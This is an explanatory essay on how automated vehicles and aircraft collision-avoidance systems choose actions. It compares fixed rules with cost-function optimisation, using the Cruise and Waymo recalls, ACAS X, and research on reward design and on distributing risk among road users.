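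Traffic law contains rules of both sorts. A green light gives a driver the right to go only because there is a shared practice of obeying traffic lights. A speed limit is closer to a summary of what is usually safe on that road, though drivers also rely on it to judge each other's speed. A practice in Rawls's sense can contain its own exceptions, as the British law on footpaths does. On this view, whoever has authority over the practice, such as the legislature, may create exceptions, but a driver in the middle of a manoeuvre may not.

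Rule-consequentialists agree with Smart that results are what matter in the end, but they use results to choose rules and then judge acts by the rules. Brad Hooker defends the position in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Applied to traffic, the reply to Smart is:

1. The best rule is the one that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it.
2. If everyone accepted "obey unless a breach would do less harm", drivers would have to apply it under time pressure, and many would lean in their own favour.
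3. They would make mistakes, and other people could no longer rely on the rule.
4. Those losses would outweigh the occasional bad result of a firm rule.

Drivers should therefore follow the firm rule, even in some cases where breaking it would have turned out better. Hooker allows exceptions to prevent disaster, which could cover the ambulance. David Lyons raised a well-known objection in the 1960s. If results decide which rules are best, a rule-consequentialist seems to have to add an exception wherever one would improve the results, until following the rule leads to the same choices as Smart's view. The usual response is that people couldn't learn a code with thousands of exceptions or predict how others would apply it.

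That response is weaker for software, which can store thousands of exceptions and doesn't get impatient. Predictability still matters, because pedestrians and other drivers don't know what is in the code, and mistakes matter too. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking a certain rule is safer once in 10,000 encounters, and that the software always recognises that case but also wrongly breaks the rule in one in 1,000 of the others. Over 10,000 encounters, the vehicle breaks the rule about 11 times, and about 10 of those are mistakes. The exception is worth having only if the one justified violation prevents more harm than the ten mistakes cause.

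Smart's argument depends on the driver knowing that the breach will do less harm, but a vehicle can only estimate this. An exception in the software also applies to every vehicle that runs it, so a developer never decides about a single act. The rule-consequentialist test suits automated vehicles better than Smart's because it covers the outcomes of all encounters, including those in which the vehicle is wrong. An exception can still pass this test, for example if it might save a patient's life and a mistake would mean rolling onto an empty pavement at walking pace.

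### The Cruise vehicle that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi steered right and braked hard, but still hit the pedestrian. It stopped, then pulled over to get out of traffic while the pedestrian was pinned under a tyre. According to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023), the taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), and the pedestrian was critically injured.

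*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes software that chose a response to each collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the vehicle would pull over, and in others it would stay where it was. This time the software classed the impact as a side collision and made the vehicle pull over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that the updated version would have kept the vehicle where it was. It estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

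The manoeuvre was an error, not a justified violation. Moving out of traffic after a collision is normally sensible, but in this case it did harm. A human driver who suspected that somebody was under the car would have stayed still despite the usual procedure. This is one reason to favour designs that can depart from a standard response.

But the case is better evidence about faulty perception than about rule-based or outcome-based planning. A planner that compared predicted outcomes could have made the same mistake if it had also registered a side impact and nobody underneath. A more rigid rule, to stay still after hitting a person, might have prevented the dragging if the software had detected that the car had hit one. It is also unclear from Cruise's description of the defect whether engineers wrote the conditions by hand or trained a model to choose the response.

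### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo vehicles began to drive past school buses that had stopped for children. Texas law, like that of other states, requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a bus with its stop signals on. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) records that the regulator began investigating after a media report of one such incident.

Waymo explains the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its vehicles already had a feature to stop them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users intended to do. The fault appeared only with the new predictions. A vehicle waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove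 on to clear the way. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and linked 12 citations, but no collisions, to the fault.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. The company believed the update made its vehicles better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents that November, after Waymo had announced its changes.

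None of these violations was justified, because waiting was both lawful and safer. They do illustrate the rule-consequentialist's worry, because children step out in front of a bus expecting traffic to stay stopped, and a change in one prediction method weakened that protection across a whole fleet. A hard constraint against passing a bus with its signals on would have kept the vehicles stopped if they recognised the signals. That favours a fixed rule for school buses, but it doesn't prove that outcome optimisation caused the fault. Waymo described the fault as a wrong priority between two aims, and two fixed rules in the wrong order would produce the same behaviour.

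A later case had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise vehicles from a distance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reported these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the taxi moved.

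A fixed rule and a cost function could both have failed here, because either would have relied on a false answer about the signals. The incident is also a reason for caution about handing decisions to a human, as recommendation 4 suggests for some situations, although the agent was answering a question of fact rather than approving a known breach.

Reports continued. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one in which a Waymo vehicle passed an Austin school bus on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall worked. It had found that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools had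 documented 19 violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the vehicle stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

The regulator's finding shows that the update didn't end the problem, though it may have had some effect. Incident counts from before and after the update aren't directly comparable, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many stopped buses the vehicles encountered. NHTSA has not yet identified what caused the later incidents, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the safety board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

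## Choosing by predicted outcome

An outcome-optimising planner compares trajectories using a score for how bad each one's outcomes would be overall. Those outcomes are uncertain, so the score has to take their probabilities into account.

### Expected cost

The simplest total is an expected cost. For each action, the software multiplies the probability of each possible harm by a score for its severity and adds up the results. It then adds weighted costs for anything else the vehicle should avoid, such as delay, discomfort or breaking a traffic rule:

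expected cost = sum of (probability × severity) over the possible harms + weighted other costs

Suppose a box falls off a lorry and the automated vehicle behind can't stop in time. It can brake in its lane and hit the box, or cross a solid line to go round it, with a small chance of meeting an oncoming car that it hasn't detected. The figures here are invented:

| | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
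|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 2% | 0.1% |
| Severity of harm | 10 | 100 |
| Chance × severity | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Penalty for the violation | none | set by the designer |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.1 + penalty |

With no penalty, the vehicle crosses the line. With a penalty of 0.05 it still crosses, because crossing totals 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 for staying in its lane. With a penalty of 0.15 it stays. The choice changes once the penalty exceeds 0.1, even though the road conditions are the same. Whoever set the penalty therefore decided this case, probably months earlier and without having it in mind.

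The severity scores can also change what the vehicle does. Somebody judged a head-on crash to be ten times as bad as hitting the box. If they had judged it more than twenty times as bad, the vehicle would stay in its lane even with no penalty. The formula counts a 0.1% chance of a harm scored 100 and a 1% chance of a harm scored 10 as equally bad, which is one of several ways to measure risk. The formula also ignores who bears the risk.

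### The case for optimising

A cost function can rank any set of actions whose results the software can predict, even in circumstances that a rule doesn't cover because its author didn't think of them. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives the example of a bus that swerves into the path of an automated vehicle on a two-lane bridge. The automated vehicle can drive off the bridge, causing a severe crash, hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate one, or try to squeeze past, which ends in a severe crash unless the bus returns to its own lane.

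No traffic code specifies which option to choose, but Goodall's formula, the same sum of probability times severity, can be used to decide. Suppose the crashes have severity scores of 90, 50 and 80, and the bus has a 10% chance of swinging back. Squeezing past then scores 72 (90% of 80), so the vehicle takes the head-on crash, which scores 50. If the chance of the bus swinging back is above 37.5%, squeezing past becomes the best option. Goodall considers the probabilities the hardest part technically and the severity scores the hardest part morally.

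Optimising also makes trade-offs explicit, because every item needs a number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests expressing every item in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation already has a figure for deaths. In 2020 it valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, which puts the cost of a one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone at $1.16. A planner that accepted that risk to save its passenger 30 seconds would be valuing the passenger's time at more than $139 an hour, which would be hard to defend in public.

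The penalty for crossing the line is harder to set. Knox and colleagues considered using the legal penalties for each offence, but fines, time lost in court and time in prison are measured in different units, and none includes the harm to other people.

Goodall didn't think a formula would be enough, partly because computers apply formulas literally. If the software measured damage by repair bills, for instance, the vehicle would steer into the cheaper of two cars. He proposed introducing ethical software in three phases. In the first, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on a public standard for minimizing overall harm. The standard would treat death as worse than injury and injury as worse than property damage, and would prioritize vulnerable road users. The vehicle would use a separate safety measure to choose between options with similar results. If the standard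 didn't cover a case or contradicted itself, the vehicle would brake and try to evade a collision.

In the second phase, people would score the options in simulated and recorded crashes, taking as long as they liked, and a neural network would learn from their scores. The first-phase rules would still limit its choices. The third phase would add explanations in ordinary language, so that investigators could find out why a vehicle acted as it did and correct it.

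In 2014 only the first phase was feasible. Waymo's current vehicles look more like the second, with a learned driving model and a separate layer that checks its trajectories. But no public standard of the kind Goodall wanted preceded them, so Waymo decides what the model learns and what its limits are.

### TCAS II and ACAS X

Aviation allows a direct comparison, because engineers have built both designs for the same job and tested them on the same encounters. The second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) is compulsory on large airliners worldwide. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and, when one looks dangerous, advises the pilots to climb, descend or hold a particular vertical speed. ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing in 2009 to replace it, gives the same kinds of advice but chooses by weighing how likely and how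 bad the possible outcomes are.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe both systems in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. All three worked at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which played a leading part in designing both. TCAS extends the two flight paths in straight lines to estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both the time and the distance are small, it issues an advisory. To choose the advisory, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots take five seconds to respond. It selects the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough.

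Engineers added many more rules to cope with noisy sensors and pilots who respond differently, but they couldn't foresee everything. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the logic at the time didn't allow it. Engineers later added a rule for this situation. Such changes are slow, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013). Version 7.1 of TCAS contained only a few changes and still took nearly six years to develop and validate.

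The two systems also predict differently. TCAS considers only the most likely path of each aircraft. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) warns that guarding against every manoeuvre that might end in a collision can cause far too many alerts. The paper's method instead considers all the possible paths and how likely each one is.

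For ACAS X, engineers supply a statistical model of how aircraft move and pilots respond, and a table of penalties and rewards. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Flight Safety Foundation (2014) reports sample values from Michael Castle, an FAA contract engineer. A near collision, which in these simulations means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a penalty of 1. An alert carries a penalty of 0.01, and telling the pilots that the conflict is over earns a reward of 0.0001.

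Suppose, using invented probabilities, that the chance of a near collision is 4% if the system stays silent and 1% if it advises a climb. Staying silent has a penalty of 0.04. Advising a climb has a penalty of 0.02, made up of 0.01 for the remaining risk and 0.01 for the alert, so the computer enters "climb" for that situation. It also records 0.02 as the penalty for being in that situation and uses that figure to work out the best action one step earlier. It repeats this until it has an entry for every situation in the model.

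In 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The aircraft carries the finished table and checks it once a second. If the engineers raised the penalty for an alert above 0.03, the system in the example would not issue one, just as a high enough penalty keeps the vehicle in its lane in the earlier example.

The method also produced behaviour that nobody had written. When the other aircraft is at almost the same altitude, the table sometimes delays the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. The delay avoids unnecessary alerts and advice that would soon need reversing. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that the behaviour surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

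### How ACAS X compared in simulation

Lincoln Laboratory tested both systems on identical encounters, with the same models of sensor noise and pilot response. To test safety, it generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data. To measure unnecessary alerts, it replayed more than 100,000 real encounters, recorded around 21 busy terminal areas, in which TCAS had alerted. These recordings are useful because over 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal operations.

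The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues report a ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. Their summary gives these changes:

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk of near collision | 59% lower |
| All alerts | 59% fewer |
| Disruptive alerts | 28% fewer |
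| Advisories that reverse direction | 65% fewer |
| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Advisories that later become stronger | 6% more |

The size of the fall in alerts is uncertain, because another passage in the same paper gives it as 50%. The last row shows an increase because ACAS X is designed to start with the least disruptive advice that should be safe and strengthen it if necessary, while TCAS often starts by advising a climb or descent and then weakens that advice.

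These are large improvements, but they come from simulations by the laboratory that designed ACAS X. The engineers also adjusted the system on the same recorded encounters used for the final comparison of alerts, so part of that gain may not carry over to other traffic. The comparison also covers only one set of rules and one optimised system. Better rules might have closed some of the gap, though the fact that a few changes took six years suggests that writing them would have been slow.

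### Who set the costs

Engineers at Lincoln Laboratory adjusted the penalties, partly by hand and partly with automated search. Holland and colleagues thank four people by name for this tuning. The team produced nine versions in fifteen months, and experts from several organisations reviewed each one and ranked what needed fixing. The FAA paid for the work. The team aimed to equal or beat TCAS on every measure, so the performance of the old rules helped define what "best" meant for the new system.

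The first version of the optimised system reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it did so ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further one infinite. An infinite penalty is a hard constraint, so the system needed at least one rule of the old kind. TCAS already had a similar rule, which allowed only one reversal when the aircraft's movements made the first advice unsafe.

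Another problem was that the engineers had left landings on parallel runways out of the model. Aircraft fly close together on purpose in these landings, and the version that Kochenderfer and colleagues tested in 2012 issued 38% more advisories during them than TCAS did. TCAS already performed so badly there that pilots often switched off its advisories during the approach, according to *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013). Engineers responded with a separate table for parallel approaches.

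In 2014 the FAA expected to approve a technical standard for ACAS X in 2018. RTCA, the US body that develops standards for aircraft electronics, published one, DO-385, in 2018. A standard lets manufacturers build the system but doesn't oblige airlines to fit it. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists versions for airliners, helicopters, and large and small unmanned aircraft.

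The method can't be applied directly to cars. Castle described a table built on five variables, and Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of situations in the model at up to 10 million. A busy junction with cyclists, pedestrians and a dozen cars has too many possible arrangements to list, so planners for cars compare a limited set of candidates or rely on a trained network. Aviation also has an agreed definition of the main outcome to avoid. A car's planner has to weigh different harms, such as a dented door and a broken leg, and there is no standard scale for comparing them.

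### Reward functions that preferred a crash

Knox and colleagues, most of them at Bosch or the University of Texas at Austin, examined how researchers had defined "best" for automated cars. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. They worked out the full reward function for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers.

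Nine of the functions allowed a comparison between two trips. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Nearly everyone would prefer the second, but seven of the nine functions gave the trip with the crash a higher score, because the car gained more points for making progress than it lost for crashing.

The next check measures how much crash risk a function accepts. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a trip that ends in a crash scores −90. Driving and staying parked then score the same on average when one trip in ten ends in a crash, because nine trips at +10 cancel one at −90. If each trip is 5 km and the crash happens halfway, that is one crash every 47.5 km. Goodall gives a US average for 2009 of one crash per vehicle every 160,000 miles (about 257,000 km). For driving and staying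 parked to score the same at that crash rate, a crash would have to score about −515,000.

Knox and colleagues estimated how often legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 crash, and none of the nine functions required a car to crash less often than that. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable. The estimates for human drivers cover only crashes reported to the police. Leaving out minor crashes may make the gap look larger, but is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000. One of the papers used a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

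Researchers may have set low penalties because, if the penalty for crashing is too high, software that still drives badly can learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with software that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it to its true value as the software improves. The final penalty should reflect how bad a crash is, regardless of how well the software drives.

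"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight checks for reward functions. One is whether the function rewards a way of driving instead of a result, as it did in at least 13 of the 19 papers reviewed. One function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Other checks look for loopholes, such as driving in circles to collect a reward for progress, and for outcomes that the function leaves out or counts twice. The last two cover how researchers chose the function and whether they published it in full. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the function until the car drove acceptably, and only one of the ten papers examined in detail described its function completely.

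The papers date from 2020 or earlier, and most of them tested software in simulation, so they are weak evidence about the rewards that companies use on public roads now. But they show that experienced researchers can write a reward function with absurd implications and not notice them. The checks take little more than arithmetic, and a regulator could ask any developer to run them.

### What learned planners aim for

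Developers usually train a learned planner by imitation, by reward or by both. In imitation, the best trajectory is the one closest to what the human driver did in a recorded scene. The software proposes a trajectory for that scene, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the proposal and the driver's trajectory.

The way developers measure the difference also affects the result. Suppose that ten recorded drivers approached the stationary van, and seven moved 2.5 metres sideways to pass it while three waited in the lane. A network trained to minimise the squared distance from all ten would produce the average, 1.75 metres, and might clip the van, though none of the drivers did. Developers can avoid this by training the network to produce several distinct trajectories with a probability for each, but something else then has to choose among them.

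A vehicle that imitates human drivers also copies their bad habits, such as the unsafe lane changes in the recordings that Esterle and colleagues studied. Goodall makes a similar point about crashes, where a driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself. People act that way under pressure but may not believe that they should. Developers can limit the training data to careful drivers, but they then have to decide who counts as careful.

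Software can learn a cost function from expert drivers, as Aurora's does, and the earlier example of the van shows how. Pulling out scored 0.9 for progress and 0.5 for time to collision, while hanging back scored 0.3 and 1. If an expert hangs back, the weight on time to collision must be more than 1.2 times the weight on progress for that choice to score best. An expert who pulls out in a different scene sets an upper limit on that ratio. Thousands of scenes narrow the range, but many sets of weights may still fit, and they can lead to different choices in situations that no expert encountered. Knox and colleagues add that developers have no obvious way to check a learned reward function when nobody knows what the right one is.

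Reinforcement learning requires somebody to write the rewards. In simulation, where Waymo uses it, the model can train on crashes and near misses that are rare in recordings, and may come to drive better than the people it first learned from. But reinforcement learning also brings back all the problems Knox and colleagues found, including some in settings that look purely technical. For example, most of the papers they studied discount future rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for every step into the future. At ten steps a second and a factor of 0.99, a crash ten seconds away counts only 37% as much as a crash now.

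A planner trained in several of these ways may have no written definition of "best". What counts as best depends on which drivers the company recorded, how it measured the difference between their driving and the planner's, how large it made each reward, and when it stopped training. Different teams may make those choices at different times.

### Errors in prediction

Every expected cost depends on probabilities that the software has to estimate. In the falling box example, crossing the line is better than staying in lane if the chance of a head-on crash is 0.1%, but no better if it is 0.2%, even without a penalty. Distinguishing these rates takes a lot of evidence, because a thousand similar manoeuvres would produce about one crash at the lower rate and two at the higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

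Choosing the lowest total makes this worse. If a planner compares 20 equally dangerous trajectories and its estimates contain random errors, it will usually pick one whose danger it has underestimated. Adding more candidates increases the chance that one looks much safer than it is.

ACAS X reduces the problem by including uncertainty in the calculation. It weights a set of possible positions and speeds for each aircraft by likelihood, and its model allows for pilots who respond early or late. It also recalculates every second, as a planner in a car does many times a second. But recalculating helps only while a safe option remains, and a car that has pulled into the oncoming lane may not have one. A fixed margin, such as Autoware's 0.7 metres from a parked van, is more robust here because it doesn't depend on an estimate of whether somebody is about to open the door, though the vehicle still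 has to measure the gap correctly.

### Missing costs

An optimiser does not account for anything its cost function omits. If the function rewards progress but has no term for comfort, the vehicle will accelerate and brake sharply whenever that helps it make progress. A cost function can also include a goal but measure it badly. Knox and colleagues first tried rewarding the share of the route completed. On that measure, a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, although most passengers would much prefer the second.

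Defenders of optimisation can answer that designers can add a missing penalty once they notice it, as the ACAS X team did for repeated reversals. The team only had to add a number to a table, whereas changing the TCAS rules could take years. But someone has to notice the omission first. The ACAS X team could inspect hundreds of simulated encounters before any passenger was at risk. Street traffic is more varied, so more omissions are likely to go unnoticed until a vehicle is on the road.

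Knox and colleagues also warn against adjusting a function until the behaviour looks right, because it may then work only in the situations the designers tried. They make an exception when the designers have learned something new about what they want. The limit on reversals seems to fit this exception, since ten reversals in 21 seconds would be unacceptable in any encounter. ACAS X also had separate measures of success, such as the risk ratio, that the engineers couldn't improve merely by changing the costs.

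### Opacity

People can read a table of penalties for different outcomes, but they can't easily read what a computer produces from it. The ACAS X table of 2012 took up about 300 megabytes and included no explanation of its entries. A neural network is even harder to inspect. Goodall feared that a manufacturer could train one to favour the passengers in its own cars, and that outsiders would find out only from years of crash statistics. Publishing the software might not help much. Lim and Taeihagh (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in AVs*, note criticism that transparency isn't enough to explain very complex algorithms.

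Hand-written rules can be opaque too. Manufacturers build TCAS software from written steps called pseudocode, which Castle said only "a small set of people really understand". The ACAS X table at least has a regular structure that engineers can plot and search. Holland and colleagues charted the advice each system gives at each altitude and time before a possible collision. The charts show that TCAS alerts when two level aircraft pass 500 feet apart and ACAS X doesn't. *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (Genin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) evaluated the safety of ACAS X by calculating the probability of each result from a mathematical model of the system.

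Engineers can't yet examine a large driving network as thoroughly, but they can test its choices from outside. If the planner scores trajectories, an examiner can give it one that ends in a crash and one in which the car stays parked, and see which scores higher. A planner trained only to imitate may have no such score, so the examiner has to watch what it does in simulation. Either way, the examiner learns only about the situations somebody thought to test, and rule-writers are limited in the same way.

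## Whose risk counts in the best outcome

An instruction to cause the least harm is incomplete until someone decides whose harm counts, how much, and whether it matters how the harm is shared.

### Between a lorry and a cyclist

Suppose an automated car with one passenger is passing a cyclist on its right while a lorry drives alongside on its left. The further left the car moves, the more room the cyclist has and the closer the passenger is to the lorry. No crash is in view, and nearly every pass ends with nobody hurt. But a large fleet repeats the manoeuvre so often that small differences in risk turn into injuries. These invented figures give the expected number of serious injuries in a billion passes:

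| Gap to the cyclist | Passengers | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 1.75 m | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 m | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2.25 m | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The table leaves out the lorry driver, who is in little danger from a car. A car that protects only its passenger passes at 1.5 metres, and one that minimises total injuries passes at 1.75. If the aim is to share the risk equally, or to keep the highest individual risk as low as possible, the best gap is 2 metres. A car that counts only the cyclist's risk leaves 2.25 metres. A law requiring at least 1.5 metres would permit all four gaps.

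The hardest choice is between 1.75 and 2 metres. With the wider gap, two fewer cyclists are injured, but three more passengers are. The case for the wider gap is that cyclists gain nothing from the car's journey and put hardly anyone else in danger, while passengers chose to travel by car. The case against it is that one more person is hurt overall, and an injured passenger suffers as much as an injured cyclist. Better crash data would make the figures more accurate but wouldn't settle this disagreement.

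Braking doesn't avoid the problem either. Dropping back behind the cyclist slows the trip and may surprise the driver behind. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue that everyday driving constantly redistributes risk among road users, and that no simple rule of thumb such as "hitting the brakes" avoids this.

### Egoistic, collective and altruistic risk

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, built a planner that can minimise any one of three risk costs:

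egoistic cost = the vehicle's own risk from collisions with others

altruistic cost = the others' risk from collisions with the vehicle

collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2

The planner adds up the chosen risk over its planning horizon, divides it by the number of other road users, and balances it against costs for straying from the intended path and speed. In the cyclist example, the collective costs for the four gaps are 6.5, 4.5, 5 and 6.5, so the collective planner passes at 1.75 metres. The egoistic planner would choose 1.5 metres and the altruistic one 2.25.

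The two sides of a possible collision can face different risks because the same crash can harm one more than the other, as when a crash that dents a car kills a cyclist. Their risks can also differ because one side knows more than the other. A car coming up through another driver's blind spot may predict that driver's movements accurately, while the driver doesn't know the car is there. The planner therefore estimates how predictable its own plan is to everyone else, and treats a surprising plan as riskier for them.

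Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge, and 65 based on recordings from a US highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs. Those three runs assumed that other road users were slightly, moderately or very unsure of the vehicle's plans.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk cost per other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It put the vehicle at much greater risk, often without protecting other road users much better than the collective planner did.

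The risk cost also changed how the vehicle drove. In one left turn at a T-junction, the egoistic planner turned before another vehicle reached the junction, while the other two planners stopped and let it pass. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and took a wider gap further back. This caution slowed the vehicle only slightly. At the T-junctions, it covered an average of 52.3 metres with the egoistic planner and between 51.7 and 52.0 metres with the collective one.

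A planner designed to minimise combined risk predictably does well on that measure. The trade-off between passengers' risk and other people's risk is more useful, and suggests that a vehicle can often protect others with a modest increase in risk to its passengers. But Tolksdorf and colleagues measured estimated risk, not crashes. They set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated road users never react to the vehicle, so a driver surprised by it cannot swerve. None of the three groups of scenarios was built around cyclists.

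The formula also counts vehicles rather than people, which leaves open whose risk is included in "collective" risk. Its severity estimate depends on speeds and on which parts of the vehicles touch, so a bus with forty passengers counts no more than a bus with only a driver.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compare the collective planner with human drivers who accept risk for the benefit of others, and cite Krügel and Uhl as evidence that drivers do this. Krügel and Uhl ran a representative German survey about how automated vehicles should behave. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit others, but people's survey answers may differ from how they drive.

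### Geisslinger's planner

The best-known earlier attempt to put a fair distribution of risk into planning software came from the Technical University of Munich. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022; journal version 2023), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp believed that theirs was the first such planner both to follow the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group and to work in traffic generally.

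The planner calculates each road user's risk on every candidate trajectory as probability times harm. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury, estimated from US crash records. It depends heavily on how abruptly a collision changes each person's speed:

A's change in speed = B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass) × their relative speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 94 per cent of the total change in velocity and the car 6 per cent. If the same car collides with a 15,000 kg lorry, the car undergoes 91 per cent. A passenger in the car is then in much the same position as the cyclist, except that the car body offers some protection. The planner uses separate harm models for protected and unprotected people to account for this difference. It ignores age, gender and other personal characteristics, which Germany's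 ethics commission on automated driving had said must not count.

Five principles then guide the choice:

| Principle | How the planner applies it | Effect in the cyclist example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | Minimises the average risk across road users | Favours 1.75 m |
| Equal treatment | Minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of people | Favours 2 m |
| Priority to the worst off | Minimises the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely | None, if a collision would be equally severe at every gap |
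| Responsibility | Gives less weight to the risk of people who helped create it | May favour a smaller gap if the cyclist breaks a rule |
| Maximum acceptable risk | Rejects trajectories above a ceiling while a better one exists | A ceiling of 8 in a billion for each person rules out 1.5 m and 2.25 m |

The planner first identifies the trajectories that stay within the ceiling. Among these, it minimises a weighted sum of the other four principles and penalties for slow progress and discomfort. If every trajectory exceeds the ceiling, it chooses one based on risk alone.

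The third row shows how much a principle can change when it becomes a formula. Geisslinger and colleagues take priority for the worst off from John Rawls's theory of justice. Their version would make the car slow down but not move over for the cyclist, even though the cyclist faces the greater danger at 1.5 metres and most people would expect the principle to protect them. The formula measures only how bad a collision would be, and moving sideways mainly changes how likely one is.

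The responsibility principle is meant to discourage behavior such as stepping in front of a car because you know it will stop. The planner treats people as responsible if a collision would happen somewhere they could not lawfully have reached. It also assigns some responsibility to whoever had room to avoid the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash, and a little to every motor vehicle because of its mass. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that software can't tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

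They also intended that endangering a responsible person should never improve the planner's score. The formula in the 2022 preprint doesn't guarantee that. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of one half in the average, but the reduction for responsibility isn't halved. A person whose responsibility is 0.6 would therefore have a negative weight in that part of the score. This may be a slip in the notation, but somebody outside the company would need access to the formula to find it.

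Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in several regions, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They compared their ethical planner, which weighted its principles equally, with a selfish planner that minimised only its own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone. The vehicle's own risk was similar under both, but the ethical planner significantly lowered the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

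The simulated crashes are weaker evidence. They mostly followed the same pattern, but the ethical planner's advantage for pedestrians and cyclists largely disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. As in the later study by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the other road users did not react to the vehicle, so the responsibility principle was not tested.

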